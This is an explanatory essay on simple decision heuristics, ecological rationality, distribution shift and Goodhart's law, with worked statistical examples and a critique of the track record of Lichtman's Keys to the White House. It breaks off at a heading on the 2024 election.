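# Simple heuristics in changing environments: why rules with a good record fail, and what follows for their rationality

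## Heuristics, test environments and Goodhart's law

A heuristic is a decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. For example, a shopper might buy the only brand they have heard of, or a saver might divide a pension equally among the funds on offer. Psychologists and statisticians have compared such rules with much more elaborate methods on records of past cases, and the simple rules have often done as well or better. But a rule with a good record can do badly once circumstances change. Both the psychology of decision making and epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief, deal with how much weight such a record deserves and whether it is rational to rely on it.

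In the 1950s, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people settle for a good-enough option because finding the best one is usually beyond them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to publish experiments on errors of judgement in the 1970s. After that, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) in *Homo Heuristicus*, the word "heuristic" came to suggest shoddy thinking that saved effort but reduced accuracy. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, adopt a definition on which a person using a heuristic skips information in order to decide faster, with less searching, or more accurately than a complex method would allow. This definition leaves it to evidence to show how much accuracy is lost, if any.

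### Five rules

In much of the research, the task is to say which of two objects has the higher value on a quantity that the person cannot look up, called the criterion. For example, the person may have to say which of two cities has more inhabitants. They have to go by cues, which are observable features that help to predict the criterion, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league.

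A cue is usually judged by its validity, which is the share of correct inferences among the cases in which the cue distinguishes between the options. Suppose we infer that a city with a top team is larger than a city without one, and two cities out of seven have such a team. The seven cities make 21 pairs, and in 10 of those pairs exactly one city has a team. If the city with the team is the larger one in 8 of the 10, the cue has a validity of 0.8. The other 11 pairs, where both cities or neither has a team, do not count, so a cue can have a high validity and still settle few cases. The figure of 0.8 is also specific to these seven cities and might be different for another seven.

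Five heuristics, each short enough to state in a line or two, show how little information a rule can use:

- Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that distinguishes between the two objects. It picks the object which that cue favours.
- Tallying counts the cues in favour of each object, gives every cue the same weight, and picks the object with the higher count.
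- The recognition heuristic covers cases in which a person has heard of only one of the two objects. As Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, state it, the person infers that the recognised object has the higher value.
- The recency heuristic predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, used it to forecast the weekly proportion of doctor visits that have to do with flu.
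- Equal division, which finance researchers write as 1/N, splits a sum of money evenly among N assets.

Take-the-best and tallying can disagree about the same pair. Suppose city A has a top football team but no university or airport, and city B has a university and an airport but no top football team. If the football team is the most valid cue, take-the-best stops there and picks A. Tallying picks B, by two cues to one.

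The rules also differ in how much the user must learn from past cases. Take-the-best requires an estimate of every cue's validity, or at least their order. Tallying requires knowing only which way each cue points, and equal division requires no data at all. All of these rules still depend on assumptions about the world. A forecaster who uses the recency heuristic does well only as long as one week is much like the next, and an investor who divides money equally assumes that past returns give no usable guide to which asset will do better.

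### Ecological rationality

Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task environment, the other is the computing power of the person acting in it, and nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade. The idea goes back to a 1956 paper in which, according to Hertwig and colleagues, Simon suggested that environments have properties that let an organism simplify how it chooses.

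The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer evaluates heuristics by their ecological rationality, the degree to which they fit the structure of the environment in which someone uses them. Older theories of rational choice, such as expected utility theory, instead prescribe one policy for every setting: list the possible outcomes of each option, weigh each outcome by its probability and its worth, and take the option with the highest total. On the ecological view, take-the-best can be called rational only relative to a particular environment.

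The recognition heuristic fits an environment only if recognition correlates with the criterion, as Goldstein and Gigerenzer acknowledge. Someone who wants to know which of two universities is richer usually cannot see their endowments, but can guess that it is the one whose name they recognise. Rich universities may appear in newspapers more often, and people are more likely to recognise names that appear often. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the newspaper a mediator. The heuristic works while both links hold, the one between the criterion and the number of mentions and the one between mentions and recognition. If newspapers wrote about universities in proportion to their scandals, people would recognise names just as easily, but recognition would be a poor guide to wealth.

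A heuristic is therefore ecologically rational only if it fits the environment where it is used, and that fit needs checking. But people check it in one environment, at one time, and then use the heuristic in another.

### Three ways to test a rule

A rule's benchmark environment is the set of past or test cases used to measure its performance. How well the rule's score predicts its performance on other cases depends on how the tester chose the benchmark cases.

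Suppose a researcher wants a rule that uses cues such as pupils' writing scores to tell which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The easiest procedure is to find the version of the rule that best reproduces the known dropout rates of all the schools, then report how often it is right about those same schools. This procedure, called fitting, measures how well a rule matches outcomes that are already known. It favours methods with many adjustable numbers, because they can match the chance features of one data set, a problem statisticians call overfitting. In 20 data sets that Gigerenzer and Brighton review, multiple regression, a standard technique that estimates a separate weight for each cue, fitted the known cases better than take-the-best or tallying did but predicted new ones less well.

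To measure how well the rule predicts, the researcher can split the schools at random, fit the rule on one half and score it on the other. This is an out-of-sample test, meaning that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. It can detect overfitting, but it cannot show how the rule would perform if conditions changed, because the two halves differ only by chance.

The harder test is to apply the rule to a different population, such as the same schools five years later or the schools of another city. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (Katsikopoulos et al., 2022) calls this out-of-population testing. It argues that sudden, unforeseen events can occur in out-of-population prediction but not in out-of-sample prediction. Its example is the swine flu, which struck while Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu from internet searches,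 was in operation.

Passing the harder test is better evidence. A rule that predicted well from one decade to the next worked despite whatever changed between those decades, but this doesn't show that it will still work after future changes.

### What can shift

A distribution shift is a statistical difference between the cases on which people test a rule and the cases on which they use it. Three kinds are worth distinguishing because they harm a rule's performance in different ways.

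A change in the mix of cases can make a cue less useful even if the cue remains just as valid. An estate agent in a suburb has learned that a house with a garage usually costs more than one without. Half the houses there have garages, so in about half of all random pairs exactly one house has a garage, and the agent can use the cue to judge which house costs more. In the city centre, only one house in fifty has a garage. The cue may be just as valid there, but it distinguishes the houses in only about one pair in twenty-five, and for the rest the agent has to use weaker cues or guess.

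The outcome can also become more or less common. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of patients with other complaints. In January, 200 of a doctor's 1,000 patients have flu. Fever occurs in 160 of them and in 80 of the other patients, so two in three feverish patients have flu. In July, only 10 of 1,000 patients have flu. Fever occurs in 8 of them and in 99 of the others, so inferring flu from fever is wrong more than nine times in ten. The inference is less reliable in July because fewer patients have flu, even though flu causes fever just as often.

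The most damaging kind of change is in the relation between a cue and the outcome it is used to predict. A passing driver can infer from a full car park outside a restaurant that the food is good, until a gym opens next door and its members start to park there. The car park is still full, and good restaurants may be as common as before, but a full car park is no longer a reliable sign of good food.

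Real changes often combine these. A falling hit rate shows that something has shifted and does not by itself show what.

### Goodhart's law

Sometimes a regularity breaks because people have begun to rely on it. The best-known statement of this comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England in 1975 when he said that any regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He made the remark in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, which discussed Britain's unhappy experience with a system of monetary control introduced in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the paper as containing the first reference to "Goodhart's Law", and Goodhart (1984) reprinted it under the title *Problems of Monetary Management*. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave a looser version,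 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele 1999) illustrates the law with an example in which sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births therefore restricts the sale of rings. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so ring sales no longer predict weddings or births. Steele insists that the law concerns real correlations, not spurious ones. The link between ring sales and births depended on the institutions and habits of the period the data came from.

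Other writers have since stretched the name well beyond monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, start from a "regulator", by which they mean anyone who has a goal, cannot observe it directly, and so selects or acts by a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A Goodhart effect occurs when the regulator's pursuit of the proxy makes its statistical relation to the goal collapse. They distinguish four variants:

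- Regressional: whoever picks the cases with the highest scores on an imperfect measure also picks the cases in which error happened to push the score up.
- Extremal: selecting for very high scores leads into a region where measure and goal no longer relate as they did among ordinary cases.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in the situation and thereby alters the link between measure and goal.
- Adversarial: some other agent, with goals different from the regulator's, causes the link to collapse.

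An example of the extremal variant is a wind instrument that may read too low above the speeds it was built for, so anyone who looks only at the highest readings will misjudge the damage to expect. The causal variant can arise when a planner uses measured wind speeds to site many windmills in one area, because the windmills may slow the wind enough to invalidate the measurements. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone. The adversarial variant includes every kind of gaming, as when people in colonial India reportedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

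In a simple model of the regressional variant, the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error. If goal and error are independent and both follow the normal bell curve with the same spread, a case that scores two points above average on M will on average lie only one point above average on G, and the other point is luck. Selecting on M still helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest. How much the error distorts selection depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same model and finds only a weak effect with normal errors. When very large errors are common enough (that is, when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the top scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G.

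A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be something the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very wide. The historical point seems right, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussion. In the regressional case, the measure tracks the goal across all cases exactly as well as it ever did, so nothing collapses. But in both this variant and Goodhart's monetary example, somebody selects by the measure, and the disappointment follows from that selection.

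### Goodhart failures and plain shift

Goodhart's law in the strict sense thus needs a person or institution that selects by a measure or acts on it. An environment can also change for reasons unrelated to the measure's use, which is plain shift. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the rule would have failed even if nobody had relied on it. The driver's rule about car parks would have failed anyway, because the gym opened for business reasons and no one involved knew or cared how passing drivers choose a restaurant. The government's rule about wedding rings would have kept predicting births if the government had left the rings alone.

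Whether people caused the change does not matter for this purpose. Hertwig and colleagues point out that settings full of strategic opponents tend to be less stable than what economists call "nature", which is a good reason to expect more shifts of every kind among people. But people also cause changes that are not responses to the rule, as the owners of the gym did.

Actual cases can combine a shift in the environment with the effect of targeting a measure, as Goodhart's own does. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, he recalls that central banks in the early 1970s looked for a measure of the money supply to steer by, and that each tended to choose the one with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Some weakening was to be expected because the environment had shifted, with the oil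 shock, the sharp rise in inflation and the property boom and bust of those years. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the central banks had chosen as targets.

That contrast is evidence of a Goodhart failure, but it is less clear which variant was involved. The regressional variant may have contributed, because a measure chosen for having the best record of several probably owed part of that record to luck. Its performance would therefore be expected to worsen more than the others' even without pressure from banks. There was also a causal route in Britain, where the Bank of England had used the apparent stability of the demand for money as an argument for lifting direct controls on credit. Once the controls were gone, banks competed hard for deposits, and Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to that competition.

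A person can deal with a plain shift by re-estimating the cues on recent cases. After a Goodhart failure, the new estimates may also fail, because the person is still selecting by them or acting on them.

Still, both failures begin when someone trusts a regularity outside the conditions in which they observed it. The driver learned about car parks on evenings before there was a gym. The government's figures on rings and births came from years when anyone could buy a ring.

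## Why simple rules score well on past cases

Heuristics owe much of their reputation to out-of-sample tests against more complex methods. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences how well take-the-best would predict compared with multiple regression, experienced decision theorists guessed it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that nobody expected it to win, but it predicted slightly more accurately than regression. The explanation is mostly statistical, and it implies limits on when a simple rule can outperform a complex method.

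### A contest on 20 data sets

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known contest in 1999. They used 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Each method estimated its weights, validities or cue directions from a training set of half the objects and then compared pairs of objects from the other half. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each data set. Some contests in the 1970s had already shown equal weights rivalling regression, but they were unfair to regression because it was the only method they tested on new cases.

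Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) report the average share of correct predictions in the 1999 contest in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*. The scores depend on whether the methods received numerical cues as exact values or only as high or low, such as a high or low writing score for a school.

| Method | Yes-or-no cues | Numerical cues |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |
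| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| Minimalist | 65% | – |

Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues in random order. Naive Bayes combines the validities of all the cues as if each cue were an independent piece of evidence.

With yes-or-no cues, take-the-best needed 2.4 cues on average to reach a decision, while regression and tallying used 7.7. It beat regression by three points on new cases, although regression had been ahead on the cases used for fitting. With numerical cues the two methods tied, because regression gained more from the extra detail. The tie is still remarkable, because take-the-best nearly always decides on the most valid cue alone when cues are numerical, since two objects seldom have exactly the same score.

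Naive Bayes did better than take-the-best on yes-or-no cues even though it uses every cue. Both methods ignore how the cues depend on one another, which regression estimates. Ignoring these dependencies therefore seems to have helped, while ignoring all but one cue seems to have slightly reduced accuracy.

All of these scores are out-of-sample, so a method that scored 71% showed only that it could predict new cases from the population it learned from. The contest did not include an out-of-population test, in which the methods might have ranked differently.

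### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe the predictions a method would make if it learned separately from each of many samples of the same size, drawn from one environment. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the truth. Variance measures how far the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

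Suppose a bakery chain opens a new branch and has to forecast its daily sales. The chain's other branches sell 100 loaves a day on average. The new branch will average 110, though nobody knows this yet, and its daily sales will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 30. One manager ignores the new branch's figures and forecasts 100 every day. This forecast is 10 loaves too low on average, so its squared bias is 100, and its variance is zero. A second manager forecasts the average of the branch's sales so far. That forecast has no bias, but after n days its variance is 900/n. Day-to-day variation in sales adds another 900 to the expected squared error of both forecasts.

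After four days the second manager's variance is 225, so the forecast that ignores the data is better, even though it is systematically too low. The two forecasts are equally good after nine days, and after 36 days the second manager's variance has fallen to 25. The first manager's advantage also depends on the bias being small. If the branch really averaged 140 loaves, the squared bias would be 1,600 and the second manager's forecast would be better after a single day.

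Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with the yearly temperature curve of an invented place. They chose a cubic curve as the true pattern, then fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 noisy readings. Quadratic curves cannot match a cubic one, but they predicted better than tenth-degree curves, which can match it but also fit the noise.

The same reasoning applies to take-the-best. Nearly all its rivals are flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best can give, so it has no advantage in bias. If it predicts better, the reason must be lower variance.

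Gigerenzer and Brighton checked this against a "greedy" version of the rule. Ordinary take-the-best computes each cue's validity once, over all pairs that the cue distinguishes. The greedy version recomputes the validity of the remaining cues after each step, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. This accounts for dependencies between cues, and Schmitt and Martignon proved in 2006 that the greedy version fits known cases better. But on the German city data, it predicted less well than the ordinary rule and about as well as several complex methods.

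They then built two artificial environments in which they knew the true relation between cues and criterion. In one, the cues worked like exam questions of increasing difficulty, where anyone who can answer a hard question can also answer the easier ones. Ordinary take-the-best predicted better there. In the other, the cues were uncorrelated and each mattered much more than the next, and the greedy version predicted better. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both environments. The second result is a reason not to credit simplicity itself, because the rule that did less computation had the higher variance.

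### How the amount of data changes the ranking

In 2003 the psychologist Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against more complex learners at judging which of two German cities is larger. The other learners were a small neural network, two methods that compare each new case with stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with larger training sets.

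Part of this reversal came from how Chater's group scored the methods, although the bakery example also gives a reason to expect it. They scored each method on all the cases, including those it had learned from. This rewards overfitting, increasingly so as the training set grows. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, when Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 and scored the methods only on new cases, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

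The ranking of methods can still reverse as data accumulate. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100. A claim that one method predicts better than another is therefore incomplete without the number of training cases.

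Some critics doubted that take-the-best is simple, because someone first has to order the cues. Juslin and Persson pointed out in 2002 that ordering nine cues for 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Katsikopoulos and colleagues responded by testing how well the rule works with little data. They trained nine methods on just two to ten objects from each of 19 data sets, repeating this 5,000 times for each training size. Tallying did best with two objects. With three or more, take-the-best with numerical cues was ahead. Its accuracy with seven objects was 74%, close to the 76% it reached when trained on half of all the objects. Regression with numerical cues needed nine objects to overtake tallying.

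A few objects are not enough to identify the best cues. Training sets of two to eight objects were more likely to put all three of the most valid cues in the wrong place in the order than to put even one of them in the right place. But how well the estimated order matched the true one had little to do with accuracy, and the correlation never rose above 0.2. Cue direction, meaning whether a high value on the cue goes with a high or a low value on the criterion, mattered more. With two training objects, the number of correctly estimated directions correlated with accuracy at between 0.6 and 0.7. Samples of two objects gave the right direction for a cue about 60% of the time, and samples of ten about 80%. Order still had some value, since take-the-best did better than its random-order variant.

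People often know the direction of a cue without collecting data. Most would guess, for instance, that cities with high unemployment also have high homelessness. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked people for the directions of the cues in ten of the data sets and used their answers in take-the-best. In most of the ten, the rule then did about as well as it would have after learning the cue order from half the objects.

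Scarce data also favour tallying. Einhorn and Hogarth found in 1975 that equal weights succeeded when the cues accounted for no more than about half the variation in the criterion, there were at most ten objects per cue, and the cues were correlated. The first condition matters because estimated weights are less reliable when the criterion is hard to predict.

### When the first cue settles the matter

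Low variance helps only if the rule's bias is also small. Take-the-best lets one cue overrule all the cues after it, which seems likely to give it a large bias. Whether this makes the rule less accurate depends on how importance is distributed among the cues.

Suppose the right way to compare two flats is to add up points for four features, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, for example), so later features cannot outweigh the first one on which the flats differ. If take-the-best checks the features in this order, it therefore always picks the same flat as the full sum. Researchers call such weights non-compensatory.

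With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the later features can together outweigh the first. A flat with only the first feature scores 5 and a flat with the other three scores 9, but take-the-best picks the former. Such conflicts are rare, however. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 different flats, which make 120 pairs. Take-the-best contradicts the weighted sum in only 7 of them, and the two flats' sums are equal in another 3.

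A related condition uses validities instead of weights. A validity of v corresponds to odds of v/(1 − v), so a validity of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1. Katsikopoulos and Martignon proved in 2006 that take-the-best is optimal if the cues are independent of one another once we know which object has the higher value, and each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all later cues. The product matters because, when cues are independent in this way, we can multiply the odds of those that agree. If three cues have validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the second and third have odds of about 2.3 and 1.5, which multiply to 3.5 and so cannot outweigh the first cue's 9. With validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, the first cue has odds of 4 and the other two have combined odds of 7, so a person should follow the other two when they both contradict the first.

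In many pairs the weights hardly matter. If one flat is at least as good as another on every feature and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and take-the-best, tallying and the weighted sum all favour it. Cumulative dominance is a weaker relation that depends only on the order of the weights. One flat cumulatively dominates another if, as features are counted from the most to the least important, its running total is never behind and is ahead at some point. It then has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights that decrease in that order. For example, a flat with the first and fourth features cumulatively dominates a flat with only the second. It does not cumulatively dominate a flat with the second and third, because after three features it is behind by two to one.

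Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, measured how often these structures occur in 51 real data sets, including the 20 from the 1999 contest. The benchmark was a carefully tuned linear regression, always applied to objects outside its training set. The table shows averages across the data sets.

| Structure | Yes-or-no cues | Numerical cues |
|---|---|---|
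| Pairs with dominance, or no difference on any cue | 51% | 25% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance, or its equivalent of a tie | 87% | 58% |
| Pairs in which the first distinguishing cue gives the same decision as the weighted sum | 93% | 83% |

Strictly non-compensatory weights were uncommon. With yes-or-no cues, an average of 17% of the fitted regressions had them, and in 32 of the 51 data sets fewer than 1% did. The high agreement in the last row must therefore come mainly from the combinations of cues that real objects have. As in the example of the flats, the later cues could together outweigh the first, but they seldom all pointed the other way.

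A rule that decided by the first cue that distinguished the options was typically almost as accurate as the regression, with a median of 99.6% of the regression's accuracy for yes-or-no cues and 96% for numerical ones. But in the worst numerical data set, its accuracy was only 51% of the regression's, which is no better than tossing a coin. The rule also took its cue order and directions from the regression, so a person who learns the wrong directions from a small sample may do much worse. Şimşek therefore concludes that heuristics can succeed in natural environments by imitating a linear model, not that any particular heuristic will.

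### Redundant cues

Looking at more cues also gains little if they mostly repeat the first. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, name two regularities that take-the-best relies on. The first is diminishing returns, where earlier cues are more important than later ones. The second is correlated information, where earlier cues predict later ones. Dieckmann and Rieskamp (2007) tested the second in simulations and experiments with people. They found that when cues are highly correlated, take-the-best does as well as or better than a rule that keeps searching until two cues favour the same object.

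As a general condition, however, redundancy is neither sufficient nor necessary, as two small constructed cases show.

In the first case, a diner uses three restaurant guides 100 times to choose the better of two restaurants. Each guide always ranks one restaurant above the other.

- In 70 of the comparisons all three guides agree, and they are right in 60.
- In 10 comparisons guide A stands alone against the other two, and it is right in 3.
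- In 10 comparisons guide B stands alone and is right in 2.
- In the last 10 guide C stands alone and is also right in 2.

Any two guides agree in 80 of the 100 comparisons, so the cues are highly redundant. Guide A is right 79 times (60 + 3 + 8 + 8), and B and C are right 77 times each. Take-the-best therefore follows A and gets 79 right. A diner who waits until two guides agree gets 83 right (60 + 7 + 8 + 8), because the majority is usually right when the guides disagree. Because of the redundancy, further search seldom changes the decision, but it usually improves the decision when it does.

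The second case goes back to the 16 possible flats, one for each combination of four features, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The features are uncorrelated across these flats. Take-the-best still judges all 120 pairs correctly if the user knows the right order of the features. Tallying gets 9 pairs wrong and has to guess in another 27.

The guides have correlated information without sharply diminishing returns, while the flats have sharply diminishing returns without correlated information. A person therefore can't judge whether one cue is enough just from how strongly the cues correlate. The person also needs to know how often the later cues combine against the first one, and which side is right when they do.

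### Heuristics as optimal inference

The conditions so far explain when heuristics nearly match or beat a more complex method. Some researchers go further and show that, under stated assumptions, heuristics are the best possible strategy.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) models a person who is unsure how reliable their own evidence is. The model uses active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Each further cue has the benefit of giving the person information about the world and the drawback of committing them more firmly to one view of how reliable their own beliefs are. If the person assigns enough probability to extreme degrees of reliability, the optimal policy is to stop after a limited number of highly valid cues. Under a further condition, which Bogdan calls Descending Dominance, this policy makes exactly the same choices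 as take-the-best.

The result depends heavily on treating commitment as a drawback. In standard Bayesian theory, free evidence never lowers the accuracy a person should expect, so someone who cares only about being right would need a different reason to stop considering it. In Bogdan's experiment, longer reasoning made language models less accurate on highly uncertain questions. This supports the general idea of stopping early but does not test the match with take-the-best.

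*Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) derives several strategies from what a decision maker already knows. Someone who knows how the cues rank in importance should use only one cue, and someone who knows only whether each cue counts for or against an option should weight them equally. Without either kind of knowledge, the best strategy is a weighted combination of the cues. The theory's predictions were supported by three experiments in which people compared pairs of options with numerical features.

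Parpart and colleagues connect tallying with regression through a prior, a person's belief about the cue weights before seeing any data. In their model, the person knows each cue's direction and expects its weight to be near zero. A number η sets how far from zero the weights may plausibly lie. If η is very large, the prior has almost no influence and the method is close to ordinary regression. As η gets smaller, all the estimated weights shrink, and the ratios between them approach one. A choice between two objects depends only on these ratios, so in the limit the method gives every cue the same weight, exactly as tallying does. Parpart and colleagues also prove that take-the-best is the limit of a Bayesian model with an ever stronger prior.

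They then tried priors of different strengths on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. Some intermediate strength beat tallying in all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. The bakery example shows why a compromise can be better than either extreme. After nine days, each manager's forecast has an error of 100, not counting noise. The average of the two forecasts has a squared bias of 25 and a variance of 25, so its error is 50.

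Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is never optimal, and that heuristics do well because they approximate a prior that suits the environment. This counts against Gigerenzer and Brighton's stronger claim that people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these required no effort. But a person has to know roughly how strong a prior to use in advance, whereas the researchers could see from the test scores which strength had worked best.

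Regression also beat tallying in these simulations, unlike in the 1999 contest, because both methods received the cue directions in advance, so regression could not get them wrong. This fits the finding that directions matter more than order when samples are small. It also means that part of the heuristics' success depends on the user's prior knowledge.

In the limit that corresponds to tallying, the training data no longer affect the weights. Someone who tallies with fixed cue directions will judge a given pair the same way after ten thousand observations as after ten, even if the observations show that one of the directions is wrong.

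## What a good track record can hide

A heuristic's score can overstate how good the heuristic is even if the world stays the same. Someone may have tested many rules and picked the one that scored best. Or the test may have contained hardly any of the events the rule is supposed to catch.

### Picking the best of many rules

Suppose 1,024 people each predict ten yes-or-no outcomes by flipping a coin. Each has a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 63%. If a newspaper then interviews only the person with the perfect record, its readers don't see the other 1,023 records, and that person's eleventh prediction still has a 50% chance of being right.

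Most real contests mix luck with skill. Suppose 1,000 forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, and ten others use a method that is right 80% of the time. On average, about 1.07 of the skilled forecasters get a perfect score (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107), and so do about 0.98 of the coin-flippers. A forecaster with a perfect record is therefore only slightly more likely than not to be skilled, and has about a 66% chance of getting the next question right.

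This drop from 100% to 66% is an example of regression to the mean. As in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the luck in a high score does not carry over to the next test. The drop is larger when people have tried more rules. An out-of-sample test doesn't prevent it if someone runs many rules on the same test cases and reports the best one, because measuring that rule's accuracy requires cases that weren't used to choose it.

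A computer can produce almost any track record. *Predicting Every Election Since 1916* (Dalvi, 2024) presents 91 lines of code that "predicted" all 28 American presidential elections from 1916 to 2024. Dalvi admits to cheating a little, though arguably not much more than pundits who advertise perfect records. Someone flipping a coin would get all 28 right about once in 268 million attempts, and a computer can easily make that many.

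### The Keys to the White House

Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, has one of the best-known records in election forecasting. In 1981 he and the Russian geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok adapted a method for predicting earthquakes to presidential elections. They called it the Keys to the White House, and it consists of 13 statements worded so that "true" favours the party in power. Three of the statements are that the party's candidate is the sitting president, that the economy is not in recession during the campaign, and that the challenger is neither charismatic nor a national hero. As Lichtman explains in History News Network's *Assuming History's a Good Guide, Trump's Going to Win*, the party keeps the White House if five or fewer statements are false and loses it otherwise.

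This is tallying with a threshold, so a recession counts exactly as much as a dull candidate. In INFORMS's *Keys to the White House* (2020), a magazine article from a society of operations researchers, Lichtman defends the equal weights by saying that unequal ones would let people argue at every election about whether the weights had distorted the result.

Defenders of simple heuristics have cited the Keys as a success. In a 2022 paper on forecasting flu, Katsikopoulos and colleagues list the Keys among the heuristics that have outperformed big-data models. They write that the rule, fixed in 1984, had correctly predicted every presidential election since, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when polls and statistical models favoured Hillary Clinton.

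Selection could have made this record look better than it is in two ways. The first is through the choice of keys. According to an account hosted by the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Lichtman began with nearly 200 yes-or-no questions, and an algorithm picked those whose answers differed most between years when the incumbent party won and years when it lost. It had only the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980 to learn from. Even if none of 200 questions had anything to do with elections, about ten would pass a test that a useless question passes one time in twenty. The Keys' fit to those 31 elections is therefore weak evidence, and the real test began in 1984.

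Second, a good track record can hide how the forecaster was chosen, since journalists seek out people who have been right. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024), by two election modellers, points out that about one coin-flipper in a thousand would get ten elections right, and that many elections are easier to call than a coin flip. In 1984, for instance, Ronald Reagan won by 18 points. Suppose an informed observer has a 90% chance of being right on each of six elections and a 50% chance on each of the other four. That observer would get all ten right about 3% of the time, so a hundred such observers would produce about three perfect records.

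The Keys still have some value. Few people have published a single rule and used it for forty years, and in 1988 Lichtman predicted that George H. W. Bush would win while Bush was far behind in the polls. But the rule leaves room for judgment. The Postrider counts only four keys as reasonably objective, and notes that Lichtman judged Barack Obama charismatic in 2008 but not in 2012. The statistician Nate Silver objected in 2011 that a forecaster can call a candidate charismatic once that candidate is ahead in the polls. If Lichtman did this, some of the Keys' accuracy came from the polls.

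### Whether 2016 was a hit

In 2016, Trump won the Electoral College, the body of state electors that formally chooses the president, but Clinton won the national popular vote by 2.1 points. Whether Lichtman's forecast was right therefore depends on whether it was about the presidency or the popular vote.

Before the 2016 election, Lichtman wrote in the History News Network article that the Keys predict the popular vote, as INFORMS (2008) had also said. By that criterion, his 2016 prediction was wrong. Lichtman later wrote that he had switched to predicting the Electoral College winner in 2016, and explained to INFORMS that Democrats now win five or six million surplus votes in California and New York that bring them no extra electors. The Postrider found no announcement of a switch before election day, and a paper Lichtman published in October 2016 still specified the popular vote. Lichtman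 cites a September 2016 interview with *The Washington Post* as evidence of the change, but according to The Postrider, he never mentions a switch in it.

Changing the criterion would not give the Keys a perfect record. Lichtman predicted wins for Al Gore in 2000 and Donald Trump in 2016. Gore won the popular vote but lost the presidency, and Trump did the reverse, so the Keys were wrong in 2016 if they predict the popular vote and wrong in 2000 if they predict the president.

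Admirers of the Keys have counted 2016 as a success both because the rule predicted Trump and because it predicted Clinton. Lichtman had six keys against the Democrats, just enough to forecast a defeat. One was the third-party key, because he expected the Libertarian Gary Johnson to get at least 5% of the vote. Johnson fell short, which left five false keys and so a forecast of a Democratic win. INFORMS accordingly credits the Keys with predicting Clinton's popular-vote victory. The count stays at five only if the Democratic nomination is treated as uncontested. Lichtman had left that key undecided, although Bernie Sanders won about 40% of the delegates, more than the usual limit of one third.

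American University's *Presidential Predictions* records that Lichtman also hedged this forecast with two qualifications, which he had never done before. He said that the third-party key might flip and that Trump was not the "generic Republican" whose victory the Keys indicated, and he warned that Trump might lose despite the Keys. Supporters could have defended the forecast after either result, so it adds very little to the Keys' track record.

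### The miss in 2024

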